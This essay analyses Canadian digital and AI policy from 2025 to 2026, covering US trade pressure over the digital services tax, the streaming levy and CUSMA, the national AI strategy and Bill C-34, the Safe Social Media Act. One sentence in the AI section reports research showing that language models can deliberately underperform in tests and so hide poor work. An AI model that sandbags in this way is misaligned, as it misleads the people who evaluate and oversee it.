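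Geist (2025) blames the Canadian government, which had for years dismissed warnings of trade retaliation. He argues that the government could have delayed the tax by a month to negotiate, or dealt with it as part of a broader agreement, as Britain did. The outcome partly supports both Geist and Tusikov. The risk was foreseeable, as Geist says, but giving up the tax did not protect Canada from further demands.

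### The streaming levy

The government retreated again a year later. On 21 May 2026 the CRTC raised streaming services' required contribution from 5 to 15 per cent of their annual Canadian revenue. For a service with C$1 billion in Canadian revenue, the charge would have risen from C$50 million to C$150 million, five times the digital services tax on the same revenue. This comparison somewhat overstates the cost, because a service could meet part of the requirement by paying for Canadian productions itself.

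Thirteen days later, on 3 June, culture minister Marc Miller directed the CRTC to review the decision. Miller said the cost "could ultimately fall on Canadian consumers through higher prices", and announced C$600 million a year in federal money for the audio and audiovisual sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Canada’s Online Streaming Act* (2026). An American stakeholder group, which may have had an interest in a high figure, had estimated that the CRTC's rules would raise US$7 billion over five years, or US$1.4 billion a year. The federal money is worth about US$426 million a year, roughly 30 per cent of that annual estimate. Taxpayers would now provide money that the government had meant to collect from streaming companies.

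The order did not abolish the CRTC's power to demand contributions. However, Geist (2026) reports in *Digital Trade Alignment* that by July a court filing had confirmed that the government would end the whole contribution framework, including the original 5 per cent. Legree (2026) reports in *‘Nothing further to report’* that the government kept to this plan in September, after trade talks had collapsed and streaming companies had refused to make scheduled payments. Carney also ruled out reviving the digital services tax. Perhaps the government expected the talks to resume, or really was worried about subscription prices.

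### The CUSMA review and the collapse of the talks

CUSMA has a 16-year term. Article 34.7 requires the three governments to review it after six years, when they can agree to extend it for another 16. On 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico supported an extension and the United States declined. The treaty remains in force, but the governments must now review it every year, according to Omnitrans' *Joint Review of the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* (2026). Without an extension, it will expire in 2036.

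In July, Trump escalated again by announcing 50 per cent tariffs on some Canadian goods, de Guzman (2026) reported in *Trump Imposes 50% Tariff Hike on Canadian Goods*. The stated reason was a dispute over alcohol, motor vehicles and dairy products, not digital laws. Trump used Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which allows the president to impose duties on countries that discriminate against American commerce.

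On 18 August, shortly before the tariffs were due to start, Trump postponed them for three days and announced a deal. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said it would include "digital trade alignment", a phrase that neither government defined. Geist expected it to cover the tax and the streaming levy, probably the end of the Online News Act, and tighter limits on Canada's power to keep data in Canada. Canada had already given up the tax and the levy, but a trade commitment would make it much harder for a later government to bring them back.

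Carney suspended the talks on 21 August. He said that last-minute American changes were "unfair, uneconomic, and called into question the reliability of any deal", according to Hislop's *Carney Ends Trade Talks as Trump Moves the Goalposts* (2026). The tariffs took effect that night on about C$28 billion of goods.

Carney gave American demands on culture and the French language as one reason. Canadian negotiators had refused to weaken the discoverability rules for streaming services. Bourcheix-Laporte (2026), in *Canada is caught between culture and commerce*, notes that this refusal appears to contradict the government's decision to scrap the levy weeks before. Geist (2026), in *Culture Off the Table*, suggests that the government was willing to give up mandatory payments for culture and news but wanted to keep its power over how services distribute and promote culture. This explanation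 fits the CRTC's later announcement that it would go ahead with discoverability rules, which Karadeglija (2026) reports in *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*.

Part of the quarrel may concern Quebec's Bill 109, which the province's legislature adopted in December 2025. The law, which is not yet in force, allows regulations on the proportion of French-language content that streaming services offer. Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S*, thinks the law intrudes on federal power over broadcasting and that the federal government would probably support a court challenge. The United States denies that French was a concern.

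Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief CUSMA negotiator, puts much more weight on tariffs. In *Why Canada Walked Away, And What to Consider for the Future*, Verheul (2026) writes that the United States offered only partial relief on cars, steel and aluminum. It also demanded that Canada automatically match certain American tariffs on other countries, which would have broken Canada's agreements with the European Union and Pacific countries. He mentions streaming only as one of several issues that added to the concessions expected of Canada. The demand to match tariffs would have been enough to prevent a deal even if the two sides had agreed on culture.

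Negotiations resumed in the autumn. Carney and Trump met for just under 20 minutes in Shenzhen on 18 November, and Carney described progress as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). Four days later Greer called the two sides "fairly close". By 25 November he said that steel, aluminum and cars were among the remaining obstacles (Caruso-Moro, 2026, *U.S. trade deal must ‘accommodate’ Canada, says Trump’s representative*). On 1 December Carney said he would expect any deal to remove the Section 338 tariffs. As of early December there was no deal, the discoverability rules were unfinished, and the levy and the tax had not returned.

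### Do the laws discriminate?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, welcomed the June order on streaming but called on Canada to go further and "eliminate discriminatory digital policies" that conflict with CUSMA (ITIF, 2026). None of the three laws singles out American companies by name, but in practice the Online News Act covers only Google and Meta, and the original streaming levy exempted services tied to Canadian broadcasters. Those broadcasters have their own spending obligations, which makes the exemption look less unfair.

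Stephens makes a good argument that even a discriminatory streaming rule would not breach the treaty, because Canada negotiated an exemption for cultural measures, although such a rule could invite a proportionate response. This defence does not cover the digital services tax, which was not a cultural measure. Stephens also disagrees with parts of the CRTC's decision, and he concedes that the treaty's details have become "largely irrelevant" because Trump's government disregards them.

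If Stephens is right about that, ITIF's proposal also has a weakness, because Canada could remove every law that ITIF considers discriminatory and still face tariffs over steel or dairy. Verheul warns that Canada cannot win an escalating tariff war because the larger American economy can do it more harm. Canada can therefore keep digital laws that the United States opposes, as Tusikov wants, only if it is willing to compensate the exporters hurt by tariffs or let them bear the loss. The regulator she proposes would add expertise without giving Canada more leverage over tariffs.

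### Who sets the American agenda

Tusikov writes that the Trump administration, "along with the U.S. tech sector", has been pressing Canada to weaken its laws. Rahimian Bajgiran goes further, concluding that "industry advocacy has become state policy". The Computer & Communications Industry Association filed its comments on the CUSMA review in November 2025. Four months later, in March 2026, the U.S. Trade Representative's annual report listed Canada's sovereign cloud plans as a trade barrier for the first time, in terms close to the filing's.

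The timing is good evidence that U.S. officials listen to the companies, but weaker evidence that the companies direct them. The USTR invites industry to report trade barriers, so its complaints normally overlap with industry submissions. Still, in complaining about cloud services, the U.S. government took up a commercial grievance that CUSMA does not clearly support, since the digital trade chapter leaves governments free to choose their own suppliers.

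The US government has its own reasons for opposing these laws. Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative in Trump's first term, accused Canada of "cultural protectionism" years before Parliament passed the Online Streaming Act. Administrations of both parties opposed the digital services tax, and members of Congress have proposed an investigation of the streaming law that could lead to tariffs. The United States has also sought digital commitments from about twenty other countries, according to Appleton's *They Already Had Almost Everything* (2026), so its demands on Canada are part of a wider trade policy.

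Business does not always get its way. Verheul reports that a large majority of American economic actors support continued free trade with Canada, yet Trump imposed the August tariffs. Meta's reported deal with Canada over news also stalled when the two governments stopped talking. The record better fits an American government that shares interests with technology companies than one that takes orders from them. The companies supply complaints and detailed proposals, and the government decides when to press them and what to accept in exchange for dropping them.

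## Online harms and artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026

The Canadian government gave way on the digital services tax and the streaming levy, but it kept trying to regulate harmful online content. Its first plan, in 2021, focused on making platforms remove harmful posts within 24 hours. After consultations, it moved to a duty to act responsibly, as Andrey, Bednar and colleagues recount in *Platform Governance in Canada*. Under this duty, platforms must assess and reduce the risks of harm on their services.

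The government brought the duty before Parliament in February 2024 in Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, describes it as three bills in one: rules for platforms, changes to criminal and human rights law on hate speech, and a powerful new regulator. The platform rules had broad support, but the hate speech changes dominated the debate for months. The government eventually agreed to split the bill, but too late to pass any of it. C-63 died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, ending the session and cancelling unfinished bills.

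### The 30-day consultation on AI

The government's first attempt at an AI law failed in the same Parliament. In autumn 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, began a "30-day national sprint" to renew the country's AI strategy. A task force of 28 people had October to gather ideas, and the public could send suggestions.

Tusikov and Haggart responded in Policy Options that November. They argued that 30 days was far too short. They also argued that the United States was becoming authoritarian, but the government was treating it as an ally in a temporary trade dispute. The dependence on American technology that Tusikov had described in May extends to much of the hardware and software in AI systems. They wrote that the companies supplying it are "beholden to the Trump administration".

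Their main example was a C$240 million agreement with Cohere, an AI company in Toronto, which they described as a deal to "enhance operations" in the public service. Cohere was working with CoreWeave, a cloud company from New Jersey, to run a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Tusikov and Haggart doubted that an American cloud provider would make Canadian data more independent. The arrangement still gives Canada more control than buying an American model run in the United States, because Cohere is Canadian and the data centre is subject to Canadian law, although CoreWeave must also obey American law.

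They also connected the agreement with the federal budget of 4 November, in which the government planned to cut 40,000 public service jobs. They thought chatbots and other AI tools would probably replace some of these workers. This was a guess, as they acknowledged that the government had published few details. Their concern about errors had a firmer basis, because Air Canada was held liable in 2024 after its chatbot gave a customer incorrect ticket information.

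In a survey of municipal, provincial and federal public servants by the consultancy KPMG, 94 per cent of respondents said that Canadian data used in large language models must be stored in Canada. About 85 per cent said there was no real understanding of, or confidence in, how the public service would develop and use AI. These answers show that staff felt unprepared, but the survey did not measure whether the tools would work.

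Tusikov and Haggart concluded that the government was neglecting "its central role as a regulator" in its hurry to spread AI. They added that Cohere, whose chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, sat on the task force, had a conflict of interest in identifying where the public sector should use AI. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada's AI task force is split*, Pineau advised the government to work mainly through existing laws and to set up a unit that would help departments write rules for their own sectors. Not all of the task force's advice came from industry. Taylor Owen of McGill University proposed a digital safety commission that could audit algorithms and penalise companies, and Doyin Adeyemi, a law and management student, wanted to ban some uses of AI outright.

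The article's boldest claim was that "Generative AI remains an unproven technology. By design, its outputs can never be trusted." The first sentence has held up poorly. Even the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank that still considers AI's productivity benefits unproven, acknowledged in 2026 that language models increasingly complete complex tasks once thought impossible for machines. AI systems can also write mathematical proofs in a form that a separate program can check step by step, so people can rely on a proof without trusting the system that wrote it.

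The second half is right about unchecked output. Language models still make up facts, as the same think tank warns, and researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform in tests. So even a very capable model can hide poor work.

Few government decisions can be checked automatically, the way software can check a formal proof. If a chatbot tells a newcomer that she does not qualify for a benefit, someone has to compare her circumstances with the rules to know whether the answer is correct. Tusikov and Haggart's caution about immigration and tax decisions is therefore better justified than their general verdict on the technology.

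### Microsoft, Kimberly Prost and EuroStack

In January 2026 Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should resist economic intimidation and should not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Tusikov, writing alone in Policy Options that February, compared the speech with the government's actions.

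A month before Davos, Microsoft had promised to invest more than C$7.5 billion in Canada over two years and to "stand up to defend" the country's digital sovereignty. Tusikov called the pledge toothless. According to her, a Microsoft executive had told a French Senate hearing in 2025 that American technology companies cannot protect data from the US government. Carney had called for coalitions of like-minded democracies, but Canada had also agreed to work on AI with the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

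Her strongest evidence is the case of Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court. In 2020 Prost and other judges authorised an investigation into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan, including by American forces. The United States later imposed sanctions on her. She cannot travel there, her credit cards were cancelled, and she lost her Apple, Google and Amazon accounts. The American government used private companies to punish a Canadian for a judicial decision. This closely resembles the method Tusikov described in *Chokepoints*, in which payment companies cut off sellers without a court ruling.

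Tusikov wants Canada to develop its own email, messaging, video-conferencing, payment and cloud storage services, or to join European efforts to do so. Her model is EuroStack, a plan by European academics that assesses Europe's dependence on American technology, from semiconductors to cloud computing, and proposes a replacement for each layer. France is building a video-conferencing tool called Visio, and the Netherlands is developing an open-source alternative to Microsoft's products.

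Such services would have let Prost keep her email and files. They would have helped less with her bank cards, because most of the international banking system shut her out as well. A Canadian payment service might have worked for her at home, but foreign banks would still have had reason to fear American penalties.

### The national AI strategy

The government published its strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. Its three themes are trust, opportunity and sovereignty. The strategy partly meets Tusikov's demands on sovereignty, since it includes investment in domestic computing capacity and Canadian-owned intellectual property.

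The strategy offers much less on regulation. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, a generally favourable assessment, finds that Canada has no clear oversight authority for AI and no specific means of enforcement against private companies, so it depends on voluntary compliance. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives likewise concludes that Canada "still lacks a meaningful legislative or regulatory framework for AI". It quotes the strategy's claim that Canadians "need to trust in its promise" if the country is to thrive. The lawyer Cynthia Khoo called the strategy "a few notches above a coercive vision board", as quoted in Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026).

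Government departments have binding rules for their own use of AI. A Treasury Board directive requires them to assess the impact of automated decisions about individuals, give notice of those decisions and explain the results. Tusikov and Haggart did not mention this directive when they asked in November 2025 what safeguards would apply to AI in public services. It answers part of their question, although it may not cover a chatbot that gives people information without making a decision.

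### What Bill C-34 would do

Days after the strategy, on 10 June 2026, culture minister Marc Miller introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It revives most of C-63's platform rules but leaves out the changes to criminal and human rights law. It also covers AI chatbots and bans children under 16 from having accounts on certain social media services.

The duty to act responsibly requires social media services to take measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" that users will see seven kinds of harmful content. Sookman (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-34*, sets out the list:

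- intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes
- content that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor
- content that induces a child to self-harm
- content used to bully a child
- content that foments hatred
- content that incites violence
- terrorist or violent extremist content

Services must remove only the first two kinds, and must do so within 24 hours. For the others, they can choose their own methods, such as warnings or limits on sharing, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Each service must publish a digital safety plan that describes its risks, what it is doing about them and how well those measures work.

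Private messages are exempt, which protects privacy but leaves out a lot of abuse. In an essay in his collection with colleagues, Sam Andrey cites an estimate that 70 per cent of reports of child sexual abuse on Facebook involved private messages on Messenger or Instagram.

The bill's definition of a chatbot service includes conversational AI systems "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Geist points out that general assistants with memory, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, would meet this test even though most people use them for other things. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or kill someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. Companies must also reduce the risk that a chatbot will pose as a person or a doctor, or manipulate users into an emotional attachment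 that cuts them off from other people.

The crisis rule responds to a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after which some people wanted AI companies to report dangerous conversations to the police. The bill instead requires companies to disclose whether they have a policy on notifying the police and how often they do so. The Canadian Press reported in *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the chatbot rules an important first step whose effect would depend on the details.

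Geist counts 50 key issues that the bill leaves to later regulations, 19 by cabinet and 31 by a new Digital Safety Commission. They include how many users a service must have before the law applies to it, so the bill does not yet cover any particular social media company.

Cabinet would decide which services must keep out children under 16, and a service could then ask the Commission for an exemption by showing that it protects children adequately. Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's own estimate, the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Platforms might therefore have to check the ages of millions of Canadians before they could get an exemption.

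The House of Commons heritage committee began hearings in November. By 5 December it had one day of testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments pass.

### The case that the bill trusts the wrong companies

In Policy Options in July 2026, Tusikov and Haggart objected to the bill's duty to act responsibly, whereas most critics had focused on the age limit. They regard the duty as corporate social responsibility, a largely voluntary approach that "looks first to companies to police themselves".

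Tusikov and Haggart base their approach on responsive regulation, an idea the Australian scholar John Braithwaite developed. Under this model, a regulator starts with education and shaming, then moves to sanctions and finally criminal prosecution if a company keeps breaking the rules. Tusikov and Haggart combine it with a scale that South Australia's environmental regulator used to sort businesses by their willingness to comply. The scale runs from "champions" and "compliant" firms, through "confused" and "careless" ones, to "criminals" and "chancers" (risk-takers).

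They place the large American social media companies, naming X, Meta and Google, closer to the criminals and chancers because, they say, these companies have repeatedly amplified hate speech, incited racist violence and spread misinformation, and Facebook contributed to genocide in Myanmar. They also report that some companies have helped Australian teenagers get around the country's age limit. They think the duty better suits companies that are "at best confused about their responsibilities".

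Haggart compares social media companies to tobacco companies. A daycare can reasonably owe children a duty of care because its business does not depend on harming them, whereas a tobacco company makes money by selling a dangerous product. Social media companies earn money from advertising and data, so they want people to keep scrolling and posts to go viral. The comparison fits these incentives better than it fits the product, since smoking harms people in normal use and a video call with a grandparent does not. Governments also impose safety duties on dangerous businesses, such as mines and chemical plants, and enforce them with inspections.

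The two authors would rather regulate design and business models directly. A regulator could require recommendation algorithms to slow the spread of discriminatory material or to give weight to whether a post is true. It could limit how much personal data platforms collect and sell, or push them towards subscriptions or towards advertising based only on what a person is searching for or reading. A person reading about tents would still see advertisements for tents, but the platform could not use a profile of her age and income to choose them. Platforms would then gain less from collecting data about her, although they would still want her to stay and see more advertisements.

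### Is "trust-based" a fair description?

The bill gives the Commission considerable power. If a platform's safety plan falsely said that its algorithm no longer recommends self-harm videos to teenagers, the Commission could inspect the company and give accredited researchers access to its data. It could then order changes, and the order would be enforceable like one from the Federal Court. It could also fine the company up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Making a false statement would be a separate offence, with fines of up to 5 per cent of revenue or C$20 million, according to Fasken's *Government of Canada Introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026).

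"Largely voluntary" is therefore a poor description of the bill. It looks much more like Braithwaite's own model, in which regulators try persuasion first and keep penalties in reserve. Tusikov and Haggart's claim that companies act first and the government judges them afterwards is better supported, because the bill leaves most of the methods to the companies and "adequate" is still undefined.

They mention the fines but still think it naive to expect meaningful compliance from companies tied to a hostile American government. Meta's news block supports this view, though Google's payments to Canadian publishers count against it. The objection also applies to their own proposals, which depend on X or Meta obeying an order to redesign its algorithm or stop targeting advertisements. A ban on targeted advertising would be easier to check than a duty to take adequate measures, and CUSMA's source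 code rule would probably let a regulator inspect an algorithm during an investigation. But these proposals would cost the companies more, giving them more reason to seek help from Washington.

The maximum penalties are better evidence for their position, because the bill cuts them to roughly half of those in C-63. A company with C$200 billion in worldwide revenue would face a maximum administrative penalty of C$6 billion instead of C$12 billion. Geist suspects the government wanted to avoid another trade battle.

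Vivek Krishnamurthy, a legal scholar whom Tusikov and Haggart quote, describes the duty as a "made-in-Canada alternative" to both American immunity for platforms and prescriptive European regulation. Supporters see this middle position as an advantage because a video site and a discussion forum create different risks, and a general duty lets each find suitable measures without the government ruling on individual posts. Tusikov and Haggart think the companies do not deserve this flexibility.

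According to MediaPolicy.ca, University of Calgary law professor Emily Laidlaw advised the heritage committee to specify in the bill what every safety plan must cover, including addictive features, recommendation algorithms and content moderation. This would cover much of what Tusikov and Haggart want on algorithms while keeping the duty. It would not restrict data collection or targeted advertising, where they disagree with the bill most. Laidlaw also proposed delaying the age limit until the Commission could consider exemptions.

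### The fear of too much power

Civil liberties groups have the opposite worry. The JCCF (2026) argues that the bill unjustifiably limits privacy, freedom of expression and parental authority, and gives the Commission broad, undefined powers. On its campaign page *Fix Bill C-34*, the digital rights group OpenMedia supports a duty of care but opposes the ban and the age checks, and calls for a more independent Commission.

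Some critics also fear censorship by proxy, in which platforms delete lawful posts to avoid fines, even though the bill does not require them to remove hateful ones. Tusikov and Haggart's suggestion that a regulator make algorithms favour true posts would increase this risk, because someone would have to decide which disputed claims were true.

Both fears could be justified, because a company could respond to a vague duty by removing too much speech and changing too little of its design. Deleting a borderline post costs a platform almost nothing, while redesigning a feed that keeps people scrolling could cost it a lot of advertising revenue. More specific rules, such as Laidlaw's amendment, would help with the design problem, but narrow definitions and a good appeals process are still needed to limit excessive removals.

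### Does platform power limit AI regulation?

Tusikov's articles on AI, two of the three written with Haggart, support a broader argument, although none of them sets it out in full:

1. American companies supply much of the infrastructure that AI in Canada depends on. Tusikov and Haggart state this in November 2025.
2. Companies that sell AI help decide how Canada uses and regulates it. The two authors raise this concern about Cohere. Tusikov had also written in May 2025 that the American technology sector was pressing Canada to weaken its digital laws, but she did not show that it had shaped Canada's AI rules.
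3. The American government can act through these companies and defend them against foreign regulation. Tusikov makes the first point with the Prost case, and the two authors make the second in July 2026.
4. A government in this position will regulate AI less strictly than it otherwise would. They only hint at this step, when they write that leaving decisions to companies would appeal to a government reluctant to regulate powerful American firms.

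If all four are true, platforms' regulatory power reduces Canada's capacity to regulate AI. The authors themselves conclude, more practically, that the government should act as a regulator and reduce its dependence on American technology.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because the best-documented corporate advice on AI came from Canadians. One was Pineau, and another was the head of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business lobby, who told the government that it was the wrong time for sweeping AI rules. There is also a serious alternative to the explanation in the fourth premise. The strategy calls for Canada to adopt AI "with urgency", so the government may avoid strict rules because it wants the technology to spread, regardless of what American companies or Trump might do.

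Bill C-34 is evidence against a strong version of the argument, since the government proposed new duties for mostly American chatbots while it was negotiating with Washington. These duties resemble laws in California and New York, which makes it harder to call them anti-American. The resemblance may not help much, because Just Security notes that the Trump administration is also challenging state AI laws. Cabinet will decide by regulation which chatbots to exclude. If it exempted ChatGPT and Gemini as part of a trade deal, the fourth premise would look much stronger.
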